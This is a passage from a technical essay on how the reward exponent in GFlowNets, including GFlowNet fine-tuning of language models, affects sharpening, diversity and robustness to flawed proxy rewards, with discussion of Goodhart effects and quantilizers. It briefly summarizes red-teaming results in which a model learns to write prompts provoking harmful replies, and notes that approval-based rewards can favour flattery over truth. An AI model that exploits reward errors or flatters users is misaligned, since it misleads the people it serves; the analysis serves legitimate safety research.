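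The choice of training paths doesn't change the target, but it affects how well the network fits it. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) note in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that training can't enforce balance in regions it doesn't visit. A network trained mostly on high-reward objects may therefore fit those well and remain inaccurate elsewhere.

Methods differ in how strongly they select. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) keeps only rebuilt objects that beat the originals, and *Flow of Reasoning* (2024) runs local search only on the best path in each batch. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) stores up to 200 of a language model's high-reward answers per prompt and rejects near-duplicates unless they score higher. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, weighting P_F more than P_B in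 the loss made the network's choices less random early in training.

### The effective exponent of a whole system

We can compare a system that selects among its outputs with one that doesn't by finding the exponent that would give the same result in a single draw. Keeping the best of 430 samples at β = 50 yields a top molecule 63% of the time, as does keeping the best of 75,000 at β = 1. A perfect sampler would need β of about 113 to match that rate in one draw.

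The equivalent exponent is much higher for near-ties. If one of the dozen top molecules has a reward of 1.001 instead of 1, a single draw at β = 200 produces it 10% of the time. The best of 22 such draws is that molecule 90% of the time, and a single draw would need a β of about 4,600 to match that. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 0.5, and no single exponent can describe the system's output.

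Selection can't make any object more than N times as likely as the sampler does, because the object kept must be among the N drawn. With β = 1 and N = 1,000, the dozen top molecules can't make up more than 1.3% of the outputs. The Q-based rules have no comparable limit. At p = 0.4, p-greedy takes the action with the highest Q at least 40% of the time, however small its probability under P_F.

β alone therefore doesn't bound how strongly the whole system optimizes. A bound would also have to account for how many samples the system draws for each one it uses, and for any search or second network that influences the construction steps.

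## Reward exponents in language models trained with GFlowNet losses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can train it with a GFlowNet loss like any other sequence builder. It can write each response only from left to right, so the backward policy's probability is always 1 and the loss needs no corrections for multiple paths. Unlike a molecule builder, the model can already write fluent text before this training starts. To keep that ability, most researchers make the original model part of the reward.

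### The original model times the exponentiated score

For a prompt x and a response y, the usual target is

p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

where π_ref is the original model's probability and r is a score. The score may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it may come from a learned model of human preferences. The exponent β applies only to the score. At β = 0 the target is therefore the original model, not the uniform distribution. In the argmax limit only the highest-scoring responses remain, in the same proportions as in the original model.

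Suppose the original model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 8% by algebra and 2% by geometry. With a right-or-wrong score, each unit of β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7. The target accuracy is 23% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 5, and at β = 15 only about three attempts in a million are wrong. Every correct solution gets the same score, so algebra stays four times as common as geometry at every β, and raising β can't collapse the target onto one method.

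With graded scores, the exponent can favor one solution over another. If a grader gave the algebraic solution 1 and the geometric solution 0.9, the algebraic one would be 18 times as common at β = 15 and about 300 billion times as common at β = 250.

### The same optimum as a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning for language models often maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

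E[r] − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1/β, multiplying the expression by β gives

β × E[r] − KL(π, π_ref) = log Z(x) − KL(π, p)

where p is the target above and Z(x) is the constant that normalizes it. The right side is largest when π equals p, so the penalized maximizer and the GFlowNet have the same optimum. This is the earlier equivalence with entropy-regularized learning, with the original model in place of the uniform distribution. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, start from this identity, but they use β for the penalty weight, so their β is the inverse of the exponent here.

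The GFlowNet version trains with the trajectory balance loss,

(log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − β × r(x, y))²

As with other GFlowNets, the training responses can come from sources other than the current model, including older versions of it. Standard reinforcement learning methods need responses from the current model, or corrections for using responses from older versions.

If the GFlowNet also trains only on fresh responses, the expected gradient of trajectory balance is proportional to the gradient of KL(π, p), as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove in *FlowRL*. By the identity above, this is also the gradient of the penalized score, up to a constant factor, so matching a distribution and maximizing with a penalty push the model in the same direction on average. Any difference in results has to come from the coefficient, the use of older samples, the noise in the gradient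 estimates or other details of training.

### Sharpening a model's own distribution

The first GFlowNet fine-tuning of language models used no outside score. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a model to sample whole sentences in proportion to π_ref(y|x)^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1. This is the target above with r = log π_ref and 1/T = 1 + β. Ordinary low-temperature sampling instead sharpens each token's probabilities separately, which can favor different sentences.

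They trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to write the next sentence after a passage of web text. For each prompt they drew eight sentences, recorded the highest likelihood the original model assigned to any of them, and measured how much the eight differed in meaning. They compared the results with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, nucleus sampling (which drops the least likely tokens), greedy generation and two forms of beam search, which keeps several likely partial sentences at once.

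At the lower temperatures, the GFlowNet-fine-tuned model found more likely sentences than diverse beam search, the best baseline. Beam search matched its likelihood when given five times as many beams as the GFlowNet had samples, but produced noticeably less varied sentences. The GFlowNet's samples were about as varied as those of the most diverse baselines. On this task, sharpening the distribution over whole sentences gave a better combination of likelihood and variety than the baselines did.

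In some of the paper's other comparisons, the methods differ in their targets as well as their losses. Hu and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to generate random integers. GFlowNet training cut the KL divergence of the model's outputs from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained the model to produce valid numbers but left their frequencies badly skewed. The PPO reward was the same for every valid number, so it did not favor even frequencies, while the GFlowNet's target was explicitly uniform. With an entropy bonus, a reinforcement learning method would have had the same uniform optimum.

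On arithmetic with a calculator, the GFlowNet learned to sample chains of reasoning in proportion to their probability under the original model, with no extra sharpening. It solved 75% of problems with four numbers, compared with 20% for supervised fine-tuning and 14% for PPO, whose outputs had high rewards but were not valid calculator calls.

In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both losses on the sharpened target. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so an exponent above 1 favors short responses. When they trained on whole-response probabilities, models trained with either trajectory balance or KL-penalized reinforcement learning quickly collapsed to very short responses. Switching to a distribution-matching loss did not help, because the target itself caused the problem. Averaging the log-probability over tokens worked at first, but the models then learned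 to repeat meaningless tokens. They made training stable by adding a term that corrects for length, which also changes the target.

### Trajectory balance with old samples

Bartoldson and colleagues use the GFlowNet loss mainly for speed. Several processors generate responses continuously and store them in a shared buffer, while another trains the model on a mixture of recent and older responses. The researchers estimate log Z(x) by averaging over a batch of responses to the same prompt instead of learning it.

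On grade-school maths problems with a right-or-wrong score, they lowered the penalty weight from 0.014 to 0.004 during training, which raises β from about 71 to 250. The model's accuracy rose from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs. Lower final penalty weights tended to give higher accuracy, but training became unstable at around 0.003, or β ≈ 330. The exponent the model achieved was evidently far below 250, because reaching the target at β = 250 would have multiplied the odds of a correct answer to each training problem by more than 10^108.

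On a summarization task, a learned model of human preferences supplied the score. The penalty weight started at 1 and ended at 0.05, so β rose from 1 to 20. Bartoldson and colleagues cut the weight early to get preferred summaries more often, accepting that the model would move further from the original. When they lowered it more slowly for their largest model, both the win rate and the distance from the original fell. With their smallest model, the method and PPO both won 86% of comparisons at almost the same distance from the original, as one would expect from two methods with the same optimum.

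The paper measures diversity only in red-teaming, where one model learns to write prompts that provoke harmful replies from another, and only at a penalty weight of 0.05. With GPT-2 models, increasing the number of processors from 4 to 64 raised the average distance between prompts from 0.42 to 0.49 and their success rate from 94.5% to 97.6%. An earlier GFlowNet without the distributed search had a distance of 0.65 and a success rate of 96.6%, so the faster system produced less varied prompts. With Llama models, a larger buffer and less emphasis on recent samples raised the distance from 0.35 to 0.37 and lowered the success rate from 98.1% to 94.8%. These results show that diversity can change considerably while the penalty weight stays fixed.

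### FlowRL and the exponent it reports

FlowRL applies trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning in maths and code. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, generated eight responses per prompt, and used a small extra network to estimate log Z(x). At β = 15, FlowRL averaged 35.6% on six maths benchmarks with the smaller model, compared to 32.5% for GRPO (a widely used method that compares responses within a group) and 32.0% for PPO. With the larger model, FlowRL averaged 48.4%, GRPO 38.3% and PPO 43.3%.

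The exponent came from an earlier red-teaming paper, and a test of other values on the smaller model supported it:

| β | Average | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 59.5% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 35.6% | 54.5% | 67.0% |
| 30 | 35.1% | 50.6% | 69.0% |

The best exponent varied between benchmarks, from 10 on AMC to 30 on MATH-500. Removing the correction for slightly outdated samples lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, about twice the range in the table. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how β affected the variety of answers.

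Two changes to the loss also give FlowRL's β an unusual meaning. First, FlowRL standardizes the scores within each group of eight. When some answers are right and some wrong, the gap between them becomes about 2 or more instead of 1. Second, to keep long responses from destabilizing training, it divides the log-probabilities by the response length |y| but doesn't divide the score. Setting the loss to zero then gives

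log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = |y| × (β × r̂ − log Z(x))

where r̂ is the standardized score. The length multiplies the exponent. For two 1,000-token responses, one right and one wrong, β = 15 would shift the odds by a factor of at least about e^30,000. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from the loss.

Training falls far short of such a target. With the smaller model, the odds of a correct answer rose less than sixfold on every benchmark. A perfectly fitted β of about 1.7 with a right-or-wrong score would have the same effect. The comparison is rough because the test problems are new and averages hide larger changes on individual problems. In practice, FlowRL's β seems to act less as an exponent than as a weight that sets how strongly the score influences each update.

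*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a successor that also divides by length, has results that fit this reading. Liu and colleagues tested β from 1 to 15 on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 37.9% at β = 1, 37.2% at 5, 38.2% at 8, 37.7% at 10 and 36.4% at 15. If the length multiplies β by hundreds or thousands, all of these settings have nearly the same target. Liu and colleagues call length normalization a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when responses have similar lengths. Equal lengths remove the bias between short and long responses, but the exponent is still multiplied by their common length.

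### Does this training prevent collapse?

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of 16 attempts at each problem from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A score of 1 meant that at least 14 attempts took essentially the same approach, and a 5 meant that no approach appeared more than three times. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most diverse baseline. Liu and colleagues used a similar test and report scores of 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

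These are large differences, but the judge rated all attempts, right or wrong. FlowRL's smaller model solved only 15% of the 2024 problems and 11% of the 2025 ones, so most of the variety it showed there would have been among failed attempts. Useful variety should also raise the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, allow a check:

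| Method | Average attempt | At least one success in 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.7% | 49.5% | 18.8 |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% | 19.6 |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% | 19.4 |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% | 18.8 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6% | 58.1% | 19.4 |

The GFlowNet-based methods did best in both columns, but extra attempts helped them no more than they helped PPO and GRPO. There is no evidence on these problems that the other methods suffered a collapse that the GFlowNet-based methods avoided.

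Liu and colleagues also question whether FlowRL matches a distribution. When they replaced its learned estimate of log Z(x) with random noise, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. They then trained it on an artificial target with three separate peaks, but after 500 steps its samples were close to uniform. A sampler can look diverse because it has not learned its target, so a high diversity score is weak evidence of a good fit. FlowRL also failed to converge on their red-teaming task and with two larger models. GFlowRL estimates log Z(x) from the batch, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, and it trained stably in all of these cases.

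Papers differ on how reliably GFlowNet training prevents mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits GFlowNets with avoiding collapse "by construction", but argues that they need special losses and extra networks, and instead changes how standard KL-penalized training assigns reward to outcomes. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* reports that language models trained with GFlowNet losses collapse in practice. It attributes this to rewards that arrive only at the end of a response and to repeated training on a small set of stored responses. The two claims are compatible because the first describes a sampler that has reached its target, while the second describes what training produces.

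With a right-or-wrong score, even a perfect fit would preserve only the balance of methods that the original model started with.

### How researchers choose the exponent

The table converts the published settings to the β used here. The values aren't directly comparable, because the scores have different scales and two of the methods divide by length.

| Work and task | β | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
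| Bartoldson and colleagues, maths | 71, rising to 250 | Accuracy, limited by unstable training |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, summaries | 1, rising to 20 | Higher win rate in exchange for more drift |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, red-teaming | 20 | Settings largely follow earlier work |
| Zhu and colleagues, maths and code | 15 | Earlier work, then benchmark accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues, default | 8 | Benchmark accuracy |

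Apart from benchmark scores and precedent, the reasons given for the choice of β are numerical stability and distance from the original model. Bartoldson and colleagues explain that a penalty is needed because learned scores can have spurious peaks, and a model that maximizes them can end up with poor and repetitive responses. But none of these papers sets β according to how often the score is wrong. That may matter little for maths problems with a known answer. For summaries, though, the training score comes from learned preferences that might be wrong, and a β chosen for a higher win rate gives those preferences more influence.

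## What sharpening does when the reward is wrong

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) argues that diverse samples protect users against a flawed reward. In drug design, the proxy is an estimate of binding strength, which contains random and systematic errors and omits other properties that matter. A molecule that binds strongly may also bind to many other proteins and be toxic, and close variants of it may share the problem. A batch of very different designs is more likely to include one that works. Kim and colleagues, in their paper on local search, also say that diverse samples with fairly high rewards are crucial for robustness to a misspecified proxy.

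This protection depends on the reward exponent β. Take the example of a million molecules with reward 0.9 and a dozen with reward 1, and suppose that the dozen score highest only because of a flaw in the proxy. They are worthless, while the million are as good as they look. A perfectly trained sampler would then give these results:

| β | Worthless samples | Average true value | Chance that a batch of 100 is all worthless |
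|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013% | 0.90 | negligible |
| 50 | 0.23% | 0.90 | negligible |
| 100 | 31% | 0.62 | negligible |
| 150 | 98.9% | 0.01 | 32% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 0.00005 | 99.4% |

Over the same range, the average proxy reward rises from 0.90 to 1.00, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see a small improvement. Diversity helps only if someone checks the candidates and can discard the bad ones. At β = 100, a chemist who tests all 100 molecules still finds about 69 good ones, but a system that uses each sample untested fails 31% of the time.

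The protection is weaker if the network misses modes, which *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) reports is common in practice. If the proxy overrates one of the modes it does find, much of the batch can fail together even at a modest exponent.

### Normal errors: real gains and growing disappointment

The example has a single flaw at the very top of the reward. Most learned proxies are slightly wrong everywhere. To model this, write the log of the proxy reward as

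log R(x) = V(x) + E(x)

where V is the log of the true value and E is the error. Suppose that across all the objects the network could build, V and E are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_value² and σ_error².

The sampler gives each object a weight of R(x)^β = exp(βV) × exp(βE). The weight is a product of one factor for V and one for E, so the two remain independent among the samples. The density of V among the samples is proportional to

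exp(−V²/(2σ_value²) + βV)

Completing the square turns this into a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of βσ_value². The same step for E gives a mean of βσ_error². So, among the samples,

average V = β × σ_value²

average E = β × σ_error²

Both grow in proportion to β, so the real share of the apparent gain stays fixed at σ_value²/(σ_value² + σ_error²). The table compares an accurate proxy, where true value accounts for 80% of the variance in log reward, with a noisy one, where it accounts for 20%. The total variance is 1 in both cases, and the figures are geometric means relative to a typical object.

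| β | Proxy reward | True value, accurate proxy | True value, noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 11 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 148 times | 55 times | 2.7 times |
| 7 | 1,097 times | 270 times | 4.1 times |

With a trillion objects, this distribution freezes at about β = 7.4, and both averages stop growing there.

Under these assumptions, no exponent makes the samples worse, but raising the exponent widens the gap between their predicted and true rewards. With the noisy proxy at β = 7, the samples' predicted reward is 1,097 times that of a typical object, while their true reward is only 4.1 times as high. This gap can still do harm if someone relies on the predicted value, for instance by skipping a test because the score is high.

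### When a few large errors take over

The reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If two objects have the same very high proxy score, the one with the higher true value must have an error that is smaller by the same amount. Under a normal distribution, smaller errors are far more common than larger ones at the extreme, so many of the top scorers rank high partly because their true values are high. If large errors are nearly as common as slightly smaller ones, a top score carries almost no information about true value.

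In an intermediate case, the threshold is β = 3. Suppose the proxy overrates one object in r³ by a factor of r or more, so one in 8 by a factor of at least 2 and one in 1,000 by a factor of at least 10. Doubling r cuts the number of such objects to an eighth and multiplies the weight of each by 2^β. Below β = 3, their combined weight falls as r grows, so the worst errors have little influence. Above β = 3, their combined weight rises with r, and the sampler concentrates on the most overrated objects it can find.

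With this error, the accurate proxy's variance in true value of 0.8, and a trillion objects, the outcome changes suddenly at about β = 3. The true value climbs to 11 times typical and stays there at any higher β, while the typical overrating jumps to about 3,000 times. If errors thin out as r to the power −a, the threshold is β = a. This is an inference from the formula for the target distribution, and it suggests that the exponents of 3 to 10 in the early GFlowNet papers are high enough to matter for some plausible errors.

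Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a more extreme case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They study KL-penalized training of language models, which has the same optimum as GFlowNet fine-tuning. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.

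For a GFlowNet, the equivalent condition applies to the error in log R. Suppose a fraction 1/x³ of objects have a log error of x or more. The largest log error among a trillion objects is then about 10,000. The object with that error outweighs all the others combined once 10,000 × β exceeds ln(10¹²), or 27.6, at about β = 0.003. Even a proportional sampler, with β = 1, would produce almost nothing else. The average true value of its samples would be no better than under random sampling, because the errors are independent of true value and large enough to determine which object is selected.

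A log error of 10,000 is implausible if the reward is a score used directly, because the proxy would have to overrate an object by a factor of e^10,000. It is more plausible if the reward is the exponential of a score, because the log reward is then the score itself, which only has to be off by 10,000. The choice of form therefore affects how much damage rare errors can do, as well as how much a given β sharpens the distribution.

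### What Kwa and colleagues proved

The central theorem in Kwa and colleagues is that if a distribution of scores has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The construction makes extreme outputs more frequent and leaves most others alone. Suppose one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that to one in a hundred increases the average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If one output in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, raising that to one in 100,000 increases the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

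If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, then as the KL divergence approaches zero, the true value can't stay above the original model's, however high the score. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value, but two further theorems do. In the first, if both are light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the optimum's true value grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. The second covers discarding every output below a score threshold. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the remaining outputs falls back to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises.

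The theorem about small divergences shows that bad high-scoring policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalized training, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together. A GFlowNet has a specific target distribution, so the outcome for a perfect sampler doesn't depend on how training proceeds. A real network can avoid the failure by never finding the overrated object. Better exploration, which GFlowNet researchers treat as simply an improvement, would remove that accidental protection.

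Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails are in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's scores also looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none high enough to matter. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

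A finite set of objects has a largest score, so no GFlowNet proxy over a finite space is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The results above apply when the errors follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Capping the reward prevents that, and many GFlowNet rewards already lie between 0 and 1. A cap has a drawback if extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to take huge losses into account. A cap also doesn't help with the false dozen, whose errors put them only 0.1 above their neighbours' scores.

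### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these models. The following identity doesn't need it:

d(average V)/dβ = Cov(V, log R)

The covariance is taken over the objects that the sampler draws at the current β. The proof repeats the differentiation that showed the average log reward can never fall, with V replacing one of the two factors of log R. Sharpening improves true value as long as higher-scoring samples also tend to be truly better, and begins to reduce it at the β where that relationship reverses.

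We can therefore test a particular proxy by drawing a batch at the current β, measuring each object's true value, and checking whether it tends to rise with log R. If it does, a small increase in β should raise the average true value, though a larger increase could still lower it. With the false dozen, the covariance is negative at every β, but at β = 1 only one draw in 75,000 reveals this, so a batch of 100 would almost certainly miss it.

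The relationship can reverse if the objects with the largest errors are themselves bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models lowered true performance. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence, since the tails of open reward models look light. The outputs with high errors may have features that people dislike. Flattery may be an example. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio notes that when the reward comes from people's approval, text that tells them what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true.

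Even an error that averages zero at every level of true value can limit how much sharpening raises the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V has a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact whenever V is above 1 or below −1. Between those values, the proxy has a normal error with variance 4. Under the GFlowNet target, an exact proxy would give an average V of 2 at β = 2. This proxy gives an average of about 0.5, and the average never exceeds 1 at any β. This happens because the mediocre objects have the noisy scores, and the luckiest of them outscore better objects.

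### A limit on harms the reward leaves out

Toxicity that no term in the reward measures is an omission, and the designer may not know how it relates to the score. The sampler's distance from random choice still limits the damage. Let h(x) be the harm from object x, zero or positive, and let u = 1/N be the probability of each object under uniform sampling. Then

average harm at β = Σ u × h(x) × (p_β(x)/u) ≤ (largest p_β(x)/u) × (average harm under uniform sampling)

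The inequality holds because replacing every ratio with the largest one cannot decrease the sum. The largest ratio belongs to the object with the highest reward and equals R_max^β divided by the average of R(x)^β over all objects. Rejection sampling needs this many random picks, on average, to produce one sample.

Suppose exactly one of the 1,000,012 molecules in the example is dangerous. The limit on the chance of drawing it is then:

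| β | Largest ratio to uniform | Highest possible chance of the dangerous molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.00011% |
| 50 | 194 | 0.019% |
| 100 | 26,000 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 83,000 | 8.3% |

If the dangerous molecule is one of the dozen, the chance of sampling it reaches the limit, and at β = 200 that chance is one in twelve. If it is one of the million, sharpening makes it rarer. The limit covers the worst case, in which the omitted harm occurs where the reward is highest. This need not be a coincidence, because the same property can cause both the high reward and the harm, as with a molecule that binds strongly to everything.

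The ratio at β = 1 is small because the rewards range only from 0.9 to 1, not because an exponent of 1 always keeps a proportional sampler close to uniform sampling. If log rewards instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 over a trillion objects, the best object is about 1,000 times as likely as under uniform sampling at β = 1, and about 54 million times as likely at β = 3.

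A designer who doesn't know how many objects have each reward can still use a cruder limit. If every reward lies between R_min and R_max, the ratio can't exceed (R_max/R_min)^β. This limit is about 20 on *QGFN*'s bit-string task. For a reward that varies by a factor of 2, with an exponent of 32, it is about 4 billion, which is too high to be useful.

These figures are for a perfect sampler. If a network finds only one of 16 equal peaks, the objects there are 16 times as likely as under its target distribution, so mode collapse can exceed the limit. Selecting the best of several samples also raises the ratio.

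### Quantilizers cap the ratio directly

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule around this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her concern that a system's utility function may omit things its operators care about. For example, a system told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash. Her rule, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and every other action gets probability zero. Average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, however wrong the proxy is.

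A GFlowNet target instead controls the KL divergence from uniform, which is the average log ratio over the samples. A very large ratio on a rarely sampled object adds little to that average. In the example with a trillion objects, the sampler at β = 3 has an average log reward of 3 and a largest ratio of 54 million. A quantilizer that keeps the top 0.36% reaches the same average log reward with a largest ratio of about 280.

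The difference between limiting KL divergence and limiting the probability ratio matters most for heavy-tailed errors. In the first construction above, the extreme outputs became 10 million times as likely as before, even though the KL divergence was only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 1% would prevent this failure because it could make those outputs at most 100 times as likely, which would bring them to one output in 10 million.

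Builders of GFlowNets could approximate a quantilizer in two ways, though none of the papers discussed here does so for this purpose. They could train on a reward that is 1 for every object above some score and nearly zero below it, or draw 1/q candidates uniformly at random and keep the best. The first method requires estimating the score that only a fraction q of objects exceed. The second requires much more computation as q shrinks, and at q = 0.36% it means drawing and scoring about 280 candidates for each output.

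### Is random choice a safe starting point?

Both upper limits multiply the harm of some base distribution, so they are useful only if that distribution does little harm. If 1% of random molecules are toxic, the limit at β = 50 is 194%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The base distribution can also be harmful for a system that runs commands on a computer, since a random command might delete files.

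A mostly harmless base distribution doesn't guarantee a harmless sampler either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that can neither hurt nor help anyone. To produce readable text, a sampler has to make some strings so much more likely than uniform that the limit becomes useless. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, wherever useful objects are rare, because the ratio has to be large enough for the sampler to find them.

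Uniform choice also depends on how the designer defines the objects. If the designer allows longer molecules, the uniform distribution shifts towards them, because there are more of them. The limit also applies to only one choice at a time. If a system makes 100 successive choices, and each can make an option up to 1.1 times as likely as under random behaviour, some sequences can become about 14,000 times as likely.

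A better base is a distribution that already produces useful and mostly safe outputs. In GFlowNet fine-tuning of language models, the base is the original model, and the bound on harm is relative to it. With a right-or-wrong score, the argmax limit is exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to the original model's success rate. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, no amount of sharpening can raise the average harm above 10 times the original level. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the bound rises to a million times the original level, so by this measure sharpening is most dangerous on tasks the original model could hardly do.

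The objection now applies to the original model instead, because someone still has to establish that it is safe enough. A harm that occurs once in a million outputs is hard to measure and can easily become much more frequent.

### Experiments with both scores

A few studies have trained GFlowNets on a proxy and then checked the samples against a better measure. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative. Kim's group started from the method in the 2022 sequence-design paper by Jain and colleagues, who had reported that it struggled to find good fluorescent proteins. Kim's group suspected that the proxy was at fault, because a GFlowNet builds sequences unlike any in the proxy's training data, and a proxy can be badly wrong about such sequences.

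One of their tasks can be checked directly because earlier laboratory work measured how strongly every eight-letter DNA sequence binds a particular protein. Kim and colleagues trained the proxy on 1,024 sequences similar to one another and compared its predictions with the measured values for all 65,536. The proxy was accurate on the sequences it had seen, but its correlation with the measured values fell sharply with distance from them. σ_error therefore grows as the sampler moves away from the data, so an error estimate from held-out data near the training set would be too low.

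Their remedy, conservative search, takes a high-scoring known sequence, masks each letter with probability δ and has the GFlowNet fill in the masked letters. A small δ keeps new sequences close to known ones, and δ = 1 is the original method. They lower δ where the proxies in an ensemble disagree. In each of ten rounds, they scored 128 new sequences with the true measure and retrained the proxy on the results. The table gives the average true score of the best 128 sequences after the last round.

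| Task | Original method | With conservative search |
|---|---|---|
| RNA binding, first target | 0.849 | 0.947 |
| DNA binding | 0.947 | 0.972 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.508 | 3.569 |
| Gene-therapy virus protein | 0.513 | 0.665 |

The gap was much wider on two harder versions of the fluorescent protein task, where the starting data were poor and far from the best sequences. The original method reached median scores of 0.21 and 0.09. With δ = 0.01, which changes two or three of the protein's 238 amino acids at a time, the medians were 1.06 and 0.86.

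These results count against a strong version of the diversity argument. On the first three tasks in the table, the original method produced more diverse batches but lower true scores than conservative search, which stays near reliable data. If the proxy is wrong across most of the space, spreading out produces a wide variety of overrated sequences. On the virus protein, conservative search improved both diversity and true scores, so the two aims don't always conflict.

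The repeated rounds also make proxy errors less harmful in these experiments than in ordinary use. When a sequence scores lower than the proxy predicted, its true score is added to the training data and corrects the proxy. There is no such correction when a sampler's outputs are used directly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Proxy*, avoid a learned reward altogether. From recorded construction paths and their true rewards, they learn which steps tend to lead to good objects and remove the unpromising ones. They then train the GFlowNet on paths that run backwards from recorded objects, using only the recorded rewards. On a molecule task with 1,500 recorded paths, they drew 5,000 samples from each network and scored them with the true measure:

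| Network | Best 10 | Best 100 | Best 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that produced the data | 7.53 | 7.22 | 6.50 |
| Trained on a learned proxy | 7.63 | 7.28 | 6.64 |
| Trained on the true measure | 7.72 | 7.41 | 6.80 |
| Trained without a proxy | 7.73 | 7.45 | 6.81 |

Using the proxy lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.17 points, but the network trained on it still scored higher than the one that produced its data. This looks like the mild case, in which part of the apparent gain is real. Chen and colleagues don't list the proxy's own scores for these samples, so the size of its error is unknown. The "true" measure is also a model, the proxy from the first GFlowNet paper. Training without a proxy removes prediction errors, but it can't account for anything the recorded rewards leave out, such as toxicity.

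Neither study varies β in its main comparisons. Kim's group varied the training algorithm, the quality of the starting data, and δ, while Chen's group varied the data and the method. Both studies show that a proxy can mislead a GFlowNet, but not at what exponent this starts or how fast it worsens as β increases.

A first test on the DNA task would take little compute. All 65,536 true scores are known, so anyone with a trained proxy could compute its target distribution exactly at each β and plot the average true score without training a GFlowNet. The curve would show where the covariance between proxy and truth turns negative, if it does. Repeating the test with proxies trained on different amounts of data would show how far that point moves as the proxy improves.

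## Sharpening a posterior over theories, and whether that creates an agent

A GFlowNet can build theories instead of molecules, with a reward that measures how well each theory explains the data. A high exponent then makes the network drop the less probable theories, even if one of them is the only theory that predicts a danger. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would judge risks by averaging over such a set of theories. Sharpening the set could make the system overconfident, and some of the same mathematics suggests it could also turn the system into an agent. The system could become overconfident without becoming an agent.

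### A theory generator and an inference machine

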